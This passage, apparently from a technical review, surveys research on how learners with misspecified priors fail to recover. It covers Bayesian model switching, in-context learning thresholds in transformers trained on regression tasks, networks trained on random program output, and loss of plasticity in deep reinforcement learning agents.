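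More generally, if the good values have a combined prior weight of w, the chance that a rival ever passes the threshold while the agent is in equilibrium is at most 1/(αw). This bound is below one only if w is above 1/α. With a threshold of 20, the overconfident artist needs a prior weight of about 5% or more on a demand of 1. The firm that learns its intercept from a smooth prior gives no weight to an intercept of exactly 36, so it would eventually switch to the true demand curve if it considered that curve.

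The same penalty applies to a correct model. If it has 100 equally weighted parameter values and only the true one supports an equilibrium, it needs a threshold of at least 100 to be safe from every rival. The pessimists' model has only one value, so any threshold above one is enough. A narrow, wrong model can therefore be more robust than a broad, correct one. In Ba's second application, people who don't fully allow for media bias may give up a correct view of politics for a cruder one that recognises only left and right.

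Persistence is a weak property, however, because it requires only a positive probability of survival. Ba shows that no model is certain to survive every rival. The results also depend on the agent using the Bayes factor to compare models. If the agent instead compared only the best-fitting parameter value of each model, a rival that included all the current model's hypotheses and some others could never fit worse. Ba proves that under this rule, no model can persist against every rival when outcomes vary continuously, whatever the threshold.

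### Too many rivals

An agent with enough rival models to choose from may abandon even the true one. In an example from Ba's appendix, an agent starts with the true model and has two actions. Each action leads to one of K equally likely outcomes, and outcome 1 brings a large loss. One action costs slightly more, so the agent correctly takes the cheaper one.

The agent also considers K rival models, one for each outcome. Each rival model predicts that the cheaper action will almost certainly lead to that model's outcome, and that outcome 1 is slightly more likely with the cheaper action than with the more expensive one. All the models make the same predictions for the more expensive action.

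Suppose there are 100 outcomes and the threshold is 20. Whichever outcome occurs first, one rival model gave it a probability of about 0.99, while the true model gave it 0.01. The Bayes factor is about 99, so the agent switches to that rival. It now chooses the more expensive action to avoid outcome 1, and because every model makes the same predictions about that action, no later observation can make it switch again.

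Hypotheses tailored to past coin flips misled the open-minded Bayesian in a similar way. Here the 100 rivals can be specified before anyone sees the data, because they cover every possible result.

The example works whenever K is greater than α + 1. Ba proves that the main theorem still holds if the agent considers at most K rivals and α is greater than K. Each rival's chance of ever passing the threshold against the truth is at most 1/α, so the chance that any of them does is at most K/α, which is below one. An agent with 100 rivals therefore needs a threshold above 100.

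An agent could also avoid the problem by combining the 100 rivals into one model with a prior weight of 0.01 on each. After the first outcome, the Bayes factor for this combined rival would be between about 1 and 2, and the chance of it ever reaching 20 would be at most 5%. Adding a hypothesis to a mixture leaves less weight for the others, whereas Ba's switcher gives every rival full weight.

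## Transformers trained on a limited set of regression tasks

Ba's agents compare models that somebody has written down. Training a neural network on many different tasks gives it a prior without anyone having to specify it. The network can then adapt to a new task from a few examples in its input without changing its weights, which is called in-context learning. If the training tasks were too few or too similar, the network may treat a new task as one of the old ones, however many examples it sees.

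### How training tasks become a prior

Suppose a program picks a task at random from a fixed list, generates some examples of it and has the network predict the next output. Training repeats this many times, adjusting the network's weights to reduce the average squared error.

Different tasks can produce the same opening examples. Among all training sequences that open with the same examples, each task's share is proportional to how often the program picks the task, multiplied by the probability of those examples under it. These two factors are the task's prior and likelihood, so its share is its posterior probability. Averaging the tasks' predictions with these shares as weights minimizes expected squared error. The predictor with the lowest possible training loss is therefore the Bayesian mixture over the training tasks, with each task's frequency in training as its prior.

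In an early experiment, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020, *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*) trained small networks with a memory on ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits for which they could calculate the exact Bayesian answer. The trained networks behaved almost identically to the Bayesian agents. Mikulik and colleagues could also translate the networks' memory states into the Bayesian agents' running tallies, and back, with little error. But they drew the test tasks from the same distribution as the training tasks, so the results don't show how a network handles a task that could not have appeared in training.

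### Two training slopes and a new one

Suppose every training task is a line through the origin with slope −1 or +1, equally often, and the noise has variance 0.25. The new task has slope 0.2. At an input of 1, an output of y adds 8y nats to the log-odds of slope +1 over slope −1. The outputs average 0.2, so each example adds 1.6 nats on average.

The table compares the ideal mixture with ridge regression, whose prior over slopes is a normal distribution, here with mean 0 and variance 1. All inputs are 1, and the outputs average exactly 0.2.

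| Examples | Log-odds for +1 | Mixture's estimate of the slope | Ridge regression's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 0.66 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 0.92 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 6.4 | 0.997 | 0.19 |
| 16 | 25.6 | 1.000 | 0.197 |

As it sees more examples, the mixture becomes increasingly certain that the slope is +1, the closer of its two hypotheses. After 16 examples, noise leads it to −1 instead about 5% of the time. The misspecified prior omits the true slope, and examples in the input can't add it. Training on more slopes would help, but a task with many input variables needs a far longer list of slopes.

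### The task diversity threshold

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger version of this test on transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Each task was a set of eight coefficients drawn from a standard normal distribution. Each output was the sum of eight random inputs, each multiplied by its coefficient, plus noise with a variance of 0.25. Each sequence contained up to 16 examples. The number of training tasks varied in powers of two up to about a million. The inputs and noise were new in every sequence, so only the tasks repeated.

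They compared each network with two reference predictors. The mixture over the training tasks is the best possible predictor on those tasks, and ridge regression is the best possible on new tasks drawn from the same normal distribution.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the network matched the mixture and did badly on new tasks. With more, it began to do better than the mixture on new tasks and worse on the training tasks. With 2^15 (32,768) tasks, it did as well as ridge regression on new tasks. The mixture still did much worse on these, because even that many tasks are sparse in eight dimensions. The coefficients of a typical new task are a distance of about 0.9 from those of the nearest training task, while a typical set of coefficients has a length of 2.8.

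The network therefore succeeded on new tasks because it departed from the exact Bayesian answer for its training tasks. If it had reached the lowest possible training loss, it would have failed on the new tasks, as the mixture did.

To see whether more training would close the gap to the mixture, Raventós and colleagues doubled and quadrupled the number of sequences per task. With up to 2^14 tasks, the extra data moved the network towards the mixture. With 2^15 or more, it moved the network towards ridge regression, even though this meant a higher training loss than the mixture's. They called the changeover the task diversity threshold, and tested what affects it:

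| Change | Effect on the threshold |
|---|---|
| Twice as many training steps | None |
| A smaller network, with half the layers and half the width | Falls to between 2^11 and 2^12 tasks |
| Training the smaller network four times as long | None |
| More layers or width in the smaller network | Rises |
| More width in the larger network | None |
| 16 or 32 inputs instead of 8 | Rises to roughly 2^15 or 2^16 tasks |
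| A stronger penalty on large weights | Falls, but predictions get worse |

The researchers tested whether the network had remembered a blurred version of the task list because it couldn't store so many tasks precisely. They replaced each task in the mixture with a small cloud of similar tasks and tuned the size of the clouds to give the best results on new tasks. The network still did better than this blurred mixture.

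### Does the general solution last?

The 2023 experiments suggested that a network above the threshold would stay close to ridge regression no matter how long it trained, but later experiments have made this less certain.

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers on nearly the same problem in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. Networks trained on 16 to 128 tasks first approached ridge regression and then moved away from it toward the mixture, while those trained on 362 or more stayed near ridge regression until training ended. The number of tasks needed to keep a network near ridge regression was far lower than the thresholds found in 2023, so it must depend on the network and the training as well as on the regression problem.

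Carroll and colleagues explain the change as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. They consider a Bayesian learner choosing between weight settings that implement ridge regression and settings that implement the mixture. The mixture's advantage in total loss grows in proportion to the number of observations, n, but the penalty for its extra complexity grows only with log n, so the learner prefers ridge regression at first and the mixture once n is large enough. By this argument, every network should eventually move away from ridge regression, and they could not explain why some of theirs didn't.

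A similar trade-off gives numerical predictions in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025). It treats training itself as Bayesian updating over two predictors, the mixture and the general solution:

log-odds for the mixture = γ × N^(1−α) × (general solution's loss − mixture's loss) − complexity penalty

N is the number of training steps, and both losses are averages on the training tasks. The penalty depends on how much longer the mixture's description is, because it has to list every task. If α were 0.5, halving the mixture's advantage would quadruple the time before it took over. Adding tasks shrinks the advantage and raises the penalty, so the time to memorisation grows faster than the number of tasks.

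After fitting three constants, Wurgaft and colleagues predicted the networks' outputs closely throughout training. The fit supports the formula but doesn't show that training works this way, especially as they had to estimate complexity from the size of compressed files. They also dispute the 2023 claim about long training. In their experiments, networks trained on many tasks still drifted slowly towards the mixture, which suggests that a threshold may only be the number of tasks above which memorising takes longer than the experiment.

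On this account, the training process starts with a prior that favours simple predictors, and the network can solve new tasks only while that prior outweighs the training data. The slow updating that delayed recovery in earlier cases makes the network useful here.

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found evidence for a real upper limit. Their tasks were Markov chains, random sequences of ten states in which the next state depends only on the current one. They identified two thresholds:

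- **About 94 chains.** Below this number, the network memorises the chains without ever learning the full general method. The parts of the network that memorise develop first and leave the parts needed for the general method with little training signal.
- **About 7,000 chains.** Below this number, a network that has learned the general method eventually switches to memorising. Above it, Gibson and colleagues hypothesise that the network keeps the general method indefinitely because it lacks the capacity to store the chains.

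To test the idea of a race, they slowed the development of the general method, which roughly doubled the lower threshold. Telling the network which chain it was seeing, which makes memorising easier, raised the threshold tenfold.

The upper threshold is extrapolated from how long the general method lasted, which was roughly proportional to 1/(7,000 − K)², where K is the number of chains. By this formula, the method should last about 12 times as long with 6,000 chains as with 3,500. No finite experiment can show that a network will never switch. But a limit on capacity would answer the question that Carroll and colleagues left open, and it fits the smaller network's lower threshold in 2023.

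### The general solution as an unfinished mixture

*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) explains that a network finds ridge regression, even though its training rewards the mixture, because ridge regression is approximately a simpler, unfinished version of the mixture.

The two-slope example shows how this can happen. When every input is 1, the mixture's estimate of the slope is

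tanh(4 × sum of the outputs)

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. A learner restricted to straight-line formulas would minimise its training error with

sum of the outputs / (number of examples + 0.25)

The best straight-line formula is exactly ridge regression, because it depends only on the mean and variance of the training slopes. These are 0 and 1, the same as for the normal distribution that ridge regression assumes. After 16 examples averaging 0.2, the learner estimates a slope of 0.197, although it has trained only on slopes of −1 and +1. If it then learns the bend in the curve, its training error falls and its estimate for the new task rises to 1.

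Turnbull and Simon derive an approximate general version for kernel regression, which combines a fixed set of functions of the input and learns the simple parts of a pattern before the complicated ones. They also trained a simple network on only four tasks with three inputs, choosing tasks with a mean of zero and equal variance in every direction. The network solved new tasks almost perfectly and had not memorised the four tasks after a billion training sequences.

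They then trained 12-layer transformers on lists of 256 tasks with eight inputs. The lists all had the same mean and variances but differed in kurtosis, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are. When the kurtosis matched that of a normal distribution, the network kept the general solution throughout training. With 30% of the usual mismatch, it memorised the tasks later than with an ordinary random list. The number of tasks therefore seems to matter mainly because a longer random list is more like the normal distribution it came from.

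*Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) presents a simplified mathematical model with the same dependence on the number of tasks. The training loss always falls, while the loss on new tasks rises during training if there are few training tasks and falls steadily if there are many.

Memorising doesn't completely erase the general solution. Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, let a transformer memorise its training tasks, then removed the components of its weights that had the least effect on its output on average. Doing this in one of the network's multilayer perceptrons, which process each position in the sequence separately, made predictions worse on the training tasks but better on new ones. The edit closed about half the gap to the network's best performance earlier in training. The same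 edit to an attention layer, which combines information from different positions, only made predictions worse. This kind of recovery requires someone to change the weights, because the network can't achieve it from the examples in its input.

### Narrow training tasks and other kinds of problem

An unfinished mixture still depends on its training tasks. If the training slopes were 0.9 and 1.1, the best straight-line formula would estimate a slope of about 0.69 after the same 16 examples, because it would start at 1 and be based on slopes that vary little.

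The range of the training tasks matters as well as their number. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) restricts the training tasks to a range of directions. A network trained on a narrow range could learn to solve new tasks inside that range but not outside it, even with many training tasks. Networks began to solve tasks outside the range once the angle that sets the range reached about 120 degrees. Changing the number of inputs or layers didn't noticeably change this angle.

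*On the Role of Depth and Looping for In-Context Learning with Task Diversity* (Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues, 2024) proves that a simplified transformer can have zero error on its training distribution and still make large errors after a tiny change in the distribution of inputs. Each added layer makes the change needed to cause these errors roughly nine times smaller. Networks that reuse the same weights in every layer avoid this problem if their training includes enough inputs with high variance. The theorem shows that such failures are possible for some training distributions, but it doesn't show that they are common.

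Wurgaft and colleagues found the switch between memorising and generalising in regression, and also when networks estimated the contents of urns or classified items. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) extends the effect of task diversity to outputs that are a nonlinear function of a weighted sum of the inputs. More varied training tasks narrowed the gap in accuracy between training tasks and new ones, both for a kernel method and for a learner that could develop its own features. The kernel method became less accurate on its training tasks, whereas the other learner mainly improved on new ones.

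These thresholds are harder to apply to language models because, as Raventós and colleagues point out, nobody has a clear way to divide ordinary text into tasks and count them. The next section covers training on the widest possible range of computable patterns, which avoids having to choose a list of tasks.

### The cost of a wrong prior over a short horizon

A network that acts on its predictions may get only a few steps on each new task. A news website, for example, may get to recommend only a few articles before a reader leaves. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, note that a grain of truth is little reassurance in such cases.

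They calculate how much a wrong prior can cost Thompson sampling, which here draws a new hypothesis at every step. Compared with using the correct prior, the expected loss of total reward is at most

2 × H² × ε × B

H is the number of steps, and B is the largest possible difference between the average rewards of two actions. The total variation distance, ε, is the largest difference between any event's probabilities under the two priors.

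The number of steps, H, appears squared for two reasons. At each step, the wrong prior changes the agent's action with probability at most 2ε on average, so the probability that it changes any action over H steps is at most 2Hε. Once the actions differ, the agent can lose up to B on each of the H steps.

If ε is 0.001 and B is 1, the limits are:

| Steps | Most that the wrong prior can cost | Largest possible loss without the bound |
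|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 10 |
| 100 | 20 | 100 |
| 500 | 500 | 500 |

Beyond 500 steps, the bound is higher than any possible loss. Simchowitz and colleagues also construct problems with many more actions than steps in which the loss is about a quarter of the bound, so any general bound must grow with the square of the number of steps. The bound extends to other methods whose choices change only gradually with the posterior, but not to every Bayesian agent. For example, if an agent always pulls an arm when its prior gives any weight to that arm being best, a tiny change in the prior can completely change its behaviour.

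An agent can reduce the harm from a wrong prior by learning its prior from earlier tasks. In a simulation with six arms and ten pulls per task, the arms formed two groups, with similar rewards within each group. An agent that used 5,000 earlier tasks to learn the average rewards and how they varied together eventually performed nearly as well as one with the correct prior. An agent that learned only the averages did much worse.

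When new tasks come from a normal distribution, the bound gives no guarantee for an agent that exactly follows a prior over a finite list of training tasks. The list has probability one under the agent's prior and zero under the normal distribution, so ε is 1 no matter how long the list is.

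## Neural networks trained on the output of random programs

The regression networks failed on new tasks when their training tasks were too few or too similar. Training a network on the output of random computer programs avoids the need to choose a list of tasks, because every computable pattern is the output of some program. In the ideal limit, the network would predict like Solomonoff induction. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) tried this with small networks in *Learning Universal Predictors*, and the networks learned many of the patterns. Later theory shows that a network can imitate a universal prior almost perfectly on average and still predict very badly in a world to which the prior gives little weight.

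### Turning random programs into training data

Feeding random bits to a universal machine samples from Solomonoff's prior, but some programs run forever. Grau-Moya and colleagues therefore stopped each program after 1,000 steps, gave it 200 memory cells and kept at most 256 symbols of output, from an alphabet of 17. They proved that the distribution of outputs converges to Solomonoff's prior as these limits rise. With any fixed limits, the distribution leaves out processes that need more time or memory, so it is a misspecified prior for them.

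The random programs are written in BrainPhoque, a language with seven instructions. Two move a pointer along a row of memory cells, two raise or lower the number in the current cell by one, two mark the start and end of a loop, and one prints the current number. Any string of these instructions is a valid program. For example, "add one, start loop, print, end loop" prints an endless row of ones. Choosing four instructions at random produces this program once in 7^4, or 2,401, attempts on average, whereas choosing 256 symbols at random from an alphabet of 17 produces all ones only once in 17^256.

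Only about 0.02% of random programs printed anything irregular. Grau-Moya and colleagues proved that sampling some instructions more often than others still gives a universal prior, as long as the probabilities are computable, every finite string of instructions has a positive probability, and that probability shrinks to zero as the string gets longer. The prior is then that of a different reference machine. By imitating the programs with irregular output, they raised the share of such programs to 2.5%, but they had not yet trained networks on the improved data when they published.

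### What the networks learned

Grau-Moya and colleagues compared transformers with four kinds of recurrent network, which read one symbol at a time and carry a memory forward. The four were a plain version, the LSTM (which keeps information for longer), one with a stack for extra storage, and one with a tape. They tested each architecture in three sizes, and the largest transformer had six layers. Training took 500,000 steps with 128 sequences per step, or 64 million sequences in all.

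They trained separate networks on three kinds of data:

| Training data | What it contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Variable-order Markov sources | Random bits whose probabilities depend on the last few bits, with the number of relevant bits varying | The largest transformers and LSTMs matched the exact Bayesian mixture |
| Formal-language tasks | Fifteen tasks, such as reversing a string or adding binary numbers | Larger networks did better, and the largest transformer was clearly the best |
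| Program output | Up to 256 symbols from each random BrainPhoque program | Larger networks generally did better, and all of them beat a rough ceiling on the exact predictor's loss |

The Markov result is the most informative because an efficient algorithm, context tree weighting, computes the exact mixture for these sources. The largest transformer's forecasts overlapped almost completely with the algorithm's, even on a single sequence.

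Nobody can compute the exact loss of Solomonoff induction on program output, so Grau-Moya and colleagues calculated an upper bound from the length of the program behind each output, after removing redundant instructions. The networks' loss was below this bound even though they never saw the programs, so they had clearly learned real patterns. But the bound is loose, because other programs can print the same output and so raise its probability. The comparison therefore can't show how close the networks came to Solomonoff induction.

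The networks trained on program output also transferred some of what they had learned to the other two kinds of data. Transformers transferred best to the formal-language tasks, although their accuracy was only slightly better than random guessing. LSTMs transferred best to the Markov sources.

The size of the training set limits how much of the prior a network can learn directly. With seven equally likely instructions, a particular nine-instruction program turns up once or twice in 64 million attempts, and a particular eleven-instruction program has about a 3% chance of turning up. The network can predict the output of most longer programs only by generalising from other programs.

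### Sequences longer than those in training

When Grau-Moya and colleagues tested the networks on sequences of 1,024 symbols, the transformers' predictions got much worse soon after the 256th symbol, where the training sequences had ended. Their errors were often about ten times as large as those of the other networks, and the LSTMs performed best.

Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026) suggest in their *Entropy* review, *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, that the likely cause is the way a transformer keeps track of order. It receives a numerical code for each symbol's position, and in training it never received the codes for positions after 256. Context tree weighting, by contrast, works at any length. The researchers add that Bayesian theory guarantees nothing about a network's behaviour outside its training distribution, even if the network matches the exact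 mixture perfectly inside it.

This matters for recovery because 256 observations may be too few to overcome a small prior weight. In the coin example, 256 flips are enough on average to overcome a prior weight of about 2^-30, but not one of 2^-1000.

### Making useful programs more common

Later experiments used other random sources. In *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, Bloem (2025) passed random characters through LSTMs with random weights, then passed some of the output through more such networks. Transformers trained only on this data predicted real data, including text and code, better than chance. On some datasets they also beat a simple statistical model that uses up to five previous characters, and larger transformers did better.

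Bloem also proved that, under certain conditions, each extra pass through a random network keeps every pattern from the earlier passes and may add new ones. However, the guaranteed weight of the earlier patterns shrinks by a constant factor with each pass. If that factor were 1,000, five more passes could reduce a pattern's weight by a factor of about 2^50, or 50 bits.

In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026), Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues found that thinly spread weight is a serious problem in practice. They searched 164 million random programs for five families of number sequences and found only arithmetic sequences, such as 1, 3, 5, 7. Networks trained on the output of these programs improved slowly with more computing power and showed little in-context learning.

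A second network then wrote the programs. It earned a reward when a program's output would push the learner's weights further in the direction they had recently been moving. By round 512, it had written programs for the Fibonacci numbers, powers of three, and quadratic and cubic sequences. The learner reached almost 100% accuracy on three tasks given only as examples in its input, including reversing a string. In principle, both methods can produce every program, so the improvement came from changing how much weight each hypothesis received, not from adding hypotheses. The networks had fewer than 25 million parameters, so it isn't clear whether the result holds for large models.

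Other researchers train models on artificial patterns before training them on ordinary text. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) used patterns from cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to a local rule. It reports that this warm-up improved a standard measure of text prediction by up to 6% and sped up training by up to 1.6 times, in models with 400 million to 3 billion parameters. However, *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) found that the benefit of such warm-ups shrinks as the amount of ordinary text grows. Repeated training on only 100 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text beat every artificial curriculum it tested.

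Genewein and colleagues argue that a large collection of text, code and mathematics can itself serve as a roughly universal training set, weighted heavily towards what people care about. As evidence, they cite experiments in which language models trained only on text compressed other kinds of data. Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, reduced image data to 48% of its original size, compared with 62% for PNG. Small transformers trained on text made the same data larger. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) objects that good compression is compatible with Solomonoff induction but doesn't establish it, because a model can compress well without weighting programs by their length.

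### How a small gap in training becomes a large error

A trained network only approximates the exact mixture, and Li and Teng calculated how much harm this can do. They measure the approximation by η, the number of bits by which the network's average log loss on a whole training sequence exceeds the mixture's. In a world with prior weight w, the total log loss beyond that of the true distribution is at most

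exact mixture: log₂(1/w)

network: 1.6 × (log₂(1/w) + η/w)

If η is 0.01 and w is 2^-30, or about one in a billion, the exact mixture loses at most 30 bits, but η/w is 10.7 million. Halving w adds one bit to the bound on the mixture's loss and doubles η/w. An η of this size is realistic for small networks, since Genewein and colleagues report gaps of roughly 0.01 for networks that predicted 256 flips of coins whose bias changed at unknown times.

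The error can be this large because training averages the loss over worlds in proportion to their weights. A network that loses 10.7 million bits in a world with a weight of 2^-30 raises its average training loss by only 0.01 bits, so training does almost nothing to reduce that loss.

### A predictor that fails after one rare opening

The formula above is only an upper limit. To show that the error can really reach the order of η/w, Li and Teng construct a predictor as follows:

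1. Choose a world that always prints the same sequence of bits, and an opening stretch of that sequence. Let q be the probability that the exact mixture gives this opening.
2. Copy the exact mixture's forecasts everywhere except after this opening. For the next N bits of the chosen sequence, forecast 50% for each outcome.
3. Set N to η/q, rounded down. In training, each altered forecast comes up with probability at most q and costs at most one bit, so together they add no more than η to the average loss.
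4. Run the predictor in the chosen world. The opening always occurs there, so the predictor makes all N bad forecasts. Each one adds one bit of log loss and 0.5 of squared error.

If q is 2^-30 and η is 0.01, the predictor predicts a fully determined sequence as if it were coin flips for 10.7 million bits. It then returns to the exact mixture's forecasts, so it recovers if it has unlimited time. At one bit per second, recovery takes about four months.

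For the error to be of order η/w, the opening must be about as improbable as the world itself, so that seeing the opening almost identifies the world. Li and Teng find infinitely many worlds with such an opening. For any m, they consider the strings of m ones, a zero and m further bits. There are 2^m of these strings but fewer than 2^m programs shorter than m bits, so at least one string has no program that short. The world prints that string and then zeros forever. Because the ones at the start show where the string ends, a standard theorem implies that q is at most a constant times w.

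The construction uses a different predictor for each world. A single predictor can't fail this badly in all of them, because its errors in every world count towards the same η.

### The average hides the failure

If the test worlds come from the same prior as the training worlds, the approximation does little harm. Li and Teng prove an exact equation for squared error:

network's average error = mixture's average error + average squared difference between their forecasts

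The last term is at most 0.69η, or 0.007 when η is 0.01. In the example, the predictor's squared error in the chosen world is 5.4 million, but that world's weight is 2^-30, so the error contributes only 0.005. The failure would therefore barely affect a benchmark score averaged over typical tasks. Li and Teng suggest that this helps explain why language models with excellent average scores can still do badly on rare tasks.

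They also consider tests with a different prior. Suppose no world's weight in the test is more than C times its weight in training. Compared with the exact mixture for the test prior, the network's average extra squared error is at most

0.69 × (√(log₂ C) + √(Cη))²

| Largest increase in weight, C | Limit on average extra squared error when η = 0.01 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.007 |
| 100 | 8.9 |
| 1,000 | 28 |
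| 1,000,000 | about 7,600 |
| 2^30 | about 7.5 million |

When C is 1, the test prior equals the training prior. When the test consists of a single world with training weight w, C is 1/w, which is the worst case again.

Li and Teng first apply this theorem to rare families of tasks. If a family makes up one millionth of the training data and the test contains nothing else, C is a million and the limit is about 7,600. Raising the family's share of the training data to 1% lowers C to 100 and the limit to 8.9, if η stays at 0.01. Developers could raise the share by collecting or generating more examples. The guarantee covers the family's average, so the network could still do badly on a rare task within the family.

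The theorem also covers fine-tuning, in which developers train a finished network further on new tasks. Fine-tuning can make the network forget old tasks, so developers often mix in some of the original data. With 90% new data and 10% old data, the limits are 0.17 for the new tasks and 3.2 for the old ones. With no old data, the theorem gives no limit for the old tasks.

The same theorem applies when the test weights come from a different reference machine. If the two machines' measures of program length differ by at most c bits, any world's weight can change by a factor of up to 2^c, and rescaling the weights can add another factor of up to 2^c, so C can be as large as 4^c. For the ordinary and gruesome machines, c was 15, so C could be as large as 4^15, or 2^30. The limit for a network with η = 0.01 is then about 7.5 million, whereas the exact predictor's error ceiling rose by only about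 10.

### Would a real network fail this badly?

Li and Teng prove that such predictors exist, but they did not test whether ordinary training produces them. The predictor in their proof handles one opening differently from all similar ones. A network that has learned to continue a run of zeros would probably also do so after an unfamiliar opening, which would make its error much smaller than the worst case. But training would do little to correct a network that didn't generalise this way, because the opening would almost never appear in the training data.

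The 2024 experiments don't settle the question. Networks made larger errors on the output of longer programs, but an exact mixture usually would too. The limit on an exact mixture's errors grows in proportion to program length, whereas the worst case for a network grows exponentially. Measuring errors over a wide range of program lengths could show which pattern real networks follow.

The theory also has a gap for networks trained on a finite sample. If an event never occurs in training, a network may give it zero probability, which makes η infinite. Li and Teng avoid this by measuring the approximation in squared error, and they prove that the error due to limited data then shrinks exponentially with the number of training sequences. However, the rate in their proof depends on the square of the probability of the rarest possible sequence. For sequences of 256 bits under a universal prior,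 that probability is at most 2^-256, so the proof guarantees nothing useful until the network has seen more than 2^512 sequences. The result also assumes that test sequences are as long as training sequences, so it doesn't cover the transformers' failure after 256 symbols. Li and Teng list longer sequences as an open problem.

Two proposed changes to training would give rare worlds more protection. The first sorts the training tasks into categories and minimises the largest gap in any category instead of the average gap. This requires category labels during training but not afterwards. The second squares each sequence's log loss before averaging, which penalises rare but very large losses more heavily. The term η/w then becomes its square root, which would reduce 10.7 million to about 3,300. However, the limit gains a term that grows with the logarithm of the sequence length, and η is here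 the gap in squared loss, which may be harder to keep as low as 0.01.

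## Deep reinforcement learning agents that overfit their early experience

Unlike the transformers in the last two sections, whose weights stayed fixed on new tasks, a deep reinforcement learning agent keeps adjusting the weights of its neural network as it acts and collects rewards. Yet heavy training on its first experiences can leave it almost unable to learn from later ones, so further training may not correct a bad start.

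### A hundred observations and 100,000 updates

Many of these agents store their experience in a replay buffer. At each update, the agent draws a random batch from the buffer and changes its weights slightly to reduce its error on that batch. The replay ratio is the number of updates per step in the environment. A high ratio lets the agent learn more from each observation, but it trains most often on the earliest ones because they have been in the buffer longest.

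In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to run using a standard algorithm, Soft Actor-Critic (SAC). SAC normally makes one update per step. In a second version, the agent collected 100 observations, made 100,000 updates on those alone and then resumed normal training. It still had not recovered after almost a million new observations.

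An agent that behaves badly also collects bad data, so either the data or the network could have caused the failure. To find out which, Nikishin and colleagues trained SAC with nine updates per step, which made it perform poorly, and gave its replay buffer to a new agent with random weights. The new agent improved quickly and came close to the best possible performance. The failing agent had therefore collected good enough data but couldn't learn from it, so its failure can't be explained by too little exploration, which trapped the dogmatic AIXI agent. In another task, an agent made no progress even though about 2% of the attempts in its buffer had reached the goal.

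### Resetting the network and keeping the data

As a remedy, Nikishin and colleagues proposed resetting some or all of the network's weights to new random values at regular intervals while keeping the buffer. The scores below are averages over the middle half of the runs, and the games and robots use different scales.

| Algorithm and tasks | What they reset | Score without resets | Score with resets |
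|---|---|---|---|
| SPR, 26 Atari games | Last of 5 layers, every 20,000 steps | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| SAC, simulated robots | Whole network, every 200,000 steps | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ, simulated robots seen through a camera | Last 3 of 7 layers, every 200,000 steps | 569 | 762 |

The benefit of resets grew with the replay ratio. At 32 updates per step, they more than doubled SAC's score. Performance drops after each reset but usually recovers quickly, because the new weights can learn from everything in the buffer. Emptying the buffer as well did a lot of harm.

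Overfitting may not be the whole explanation for the primed agent's failure. SAC learns partly from its own predictions of future reward, so errors can compound until the predictions become far too large. Nikishin and colleagues saw these predictions stay too high for hundreds of thousands of steps. *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios* (2024) repeats the priming experiment on a simpler task and focuses on this divergence. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, trained SAC with noise in its observations and actions. In their hardest settings, unstable value predictions did more damage than a gradual loss of the ability to learn.

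### Two thousand classification tasks in a row

That gradual loss is called loss of plasticity. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) studied it first in image classification, where the learner has no influence over its data. Each task was to tell two kinds of picture apart, such as cats and houses. The network made 250 passes through 1,200 training images, was tested on 200 others and moved on to a new pair. The tasks did not get harder, so falling accuracy meant the network was learning less well.

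In an earlier version of the paper, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, 2023), accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a linear network, which has no hidden layers. Different update sizes changed when the decline began but did not prevent it.

Earlier training can help over a shorter series. In another experiment, the network learned to recognise 100 kinds of object, with five new kinds added at a time. It did better than a network trained from scratch on the same images for up to 40 kinds, but its accuracy was 5% lower than that network's with all 100.

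Dohare and colleagues also trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk using PPO, a common algorithm that keeps little past data. When they changed the floor's friction every 2 million steps, PPO did well until the first change and then got steadily worse. With constant friction, it improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, the robot failed in every episode. Such experiments typically stop at 3 million steps, which would hide the collapse. Forgetting also contributed, since the agent lost a good policy and then couldn't relearn one.

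### Replacing the least useful units

Resetting a whole network makes little sense without a large buffer to relearn from. Dohare and colleagues instead replace a few units at a time, using a method they call continual backpropagation:

1. Keep a running score for each unit, equal to the size of its output multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights.
2. At a slow, fixed rate, select the unit with the lowest score, leaving out units that are too new to judge.
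3. Give that unit new random incoming weights, and set its outgoing weights to zero so that it doesn't disturb the network at first.

In a layer of 512 units, this replaced about one unit every 200 updates. The network kept its accuracy over 5,000 image tasks. On the last task, it reached its best accuracy after ten passes through the data, compared with about 125 for a new network, so it was still benefiting from earlier tasks. With a small penalty on large weights added, PPO kept improving throughout the 50 million steps of the constant-friction experiment.

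### Why a trained network responds less to new data

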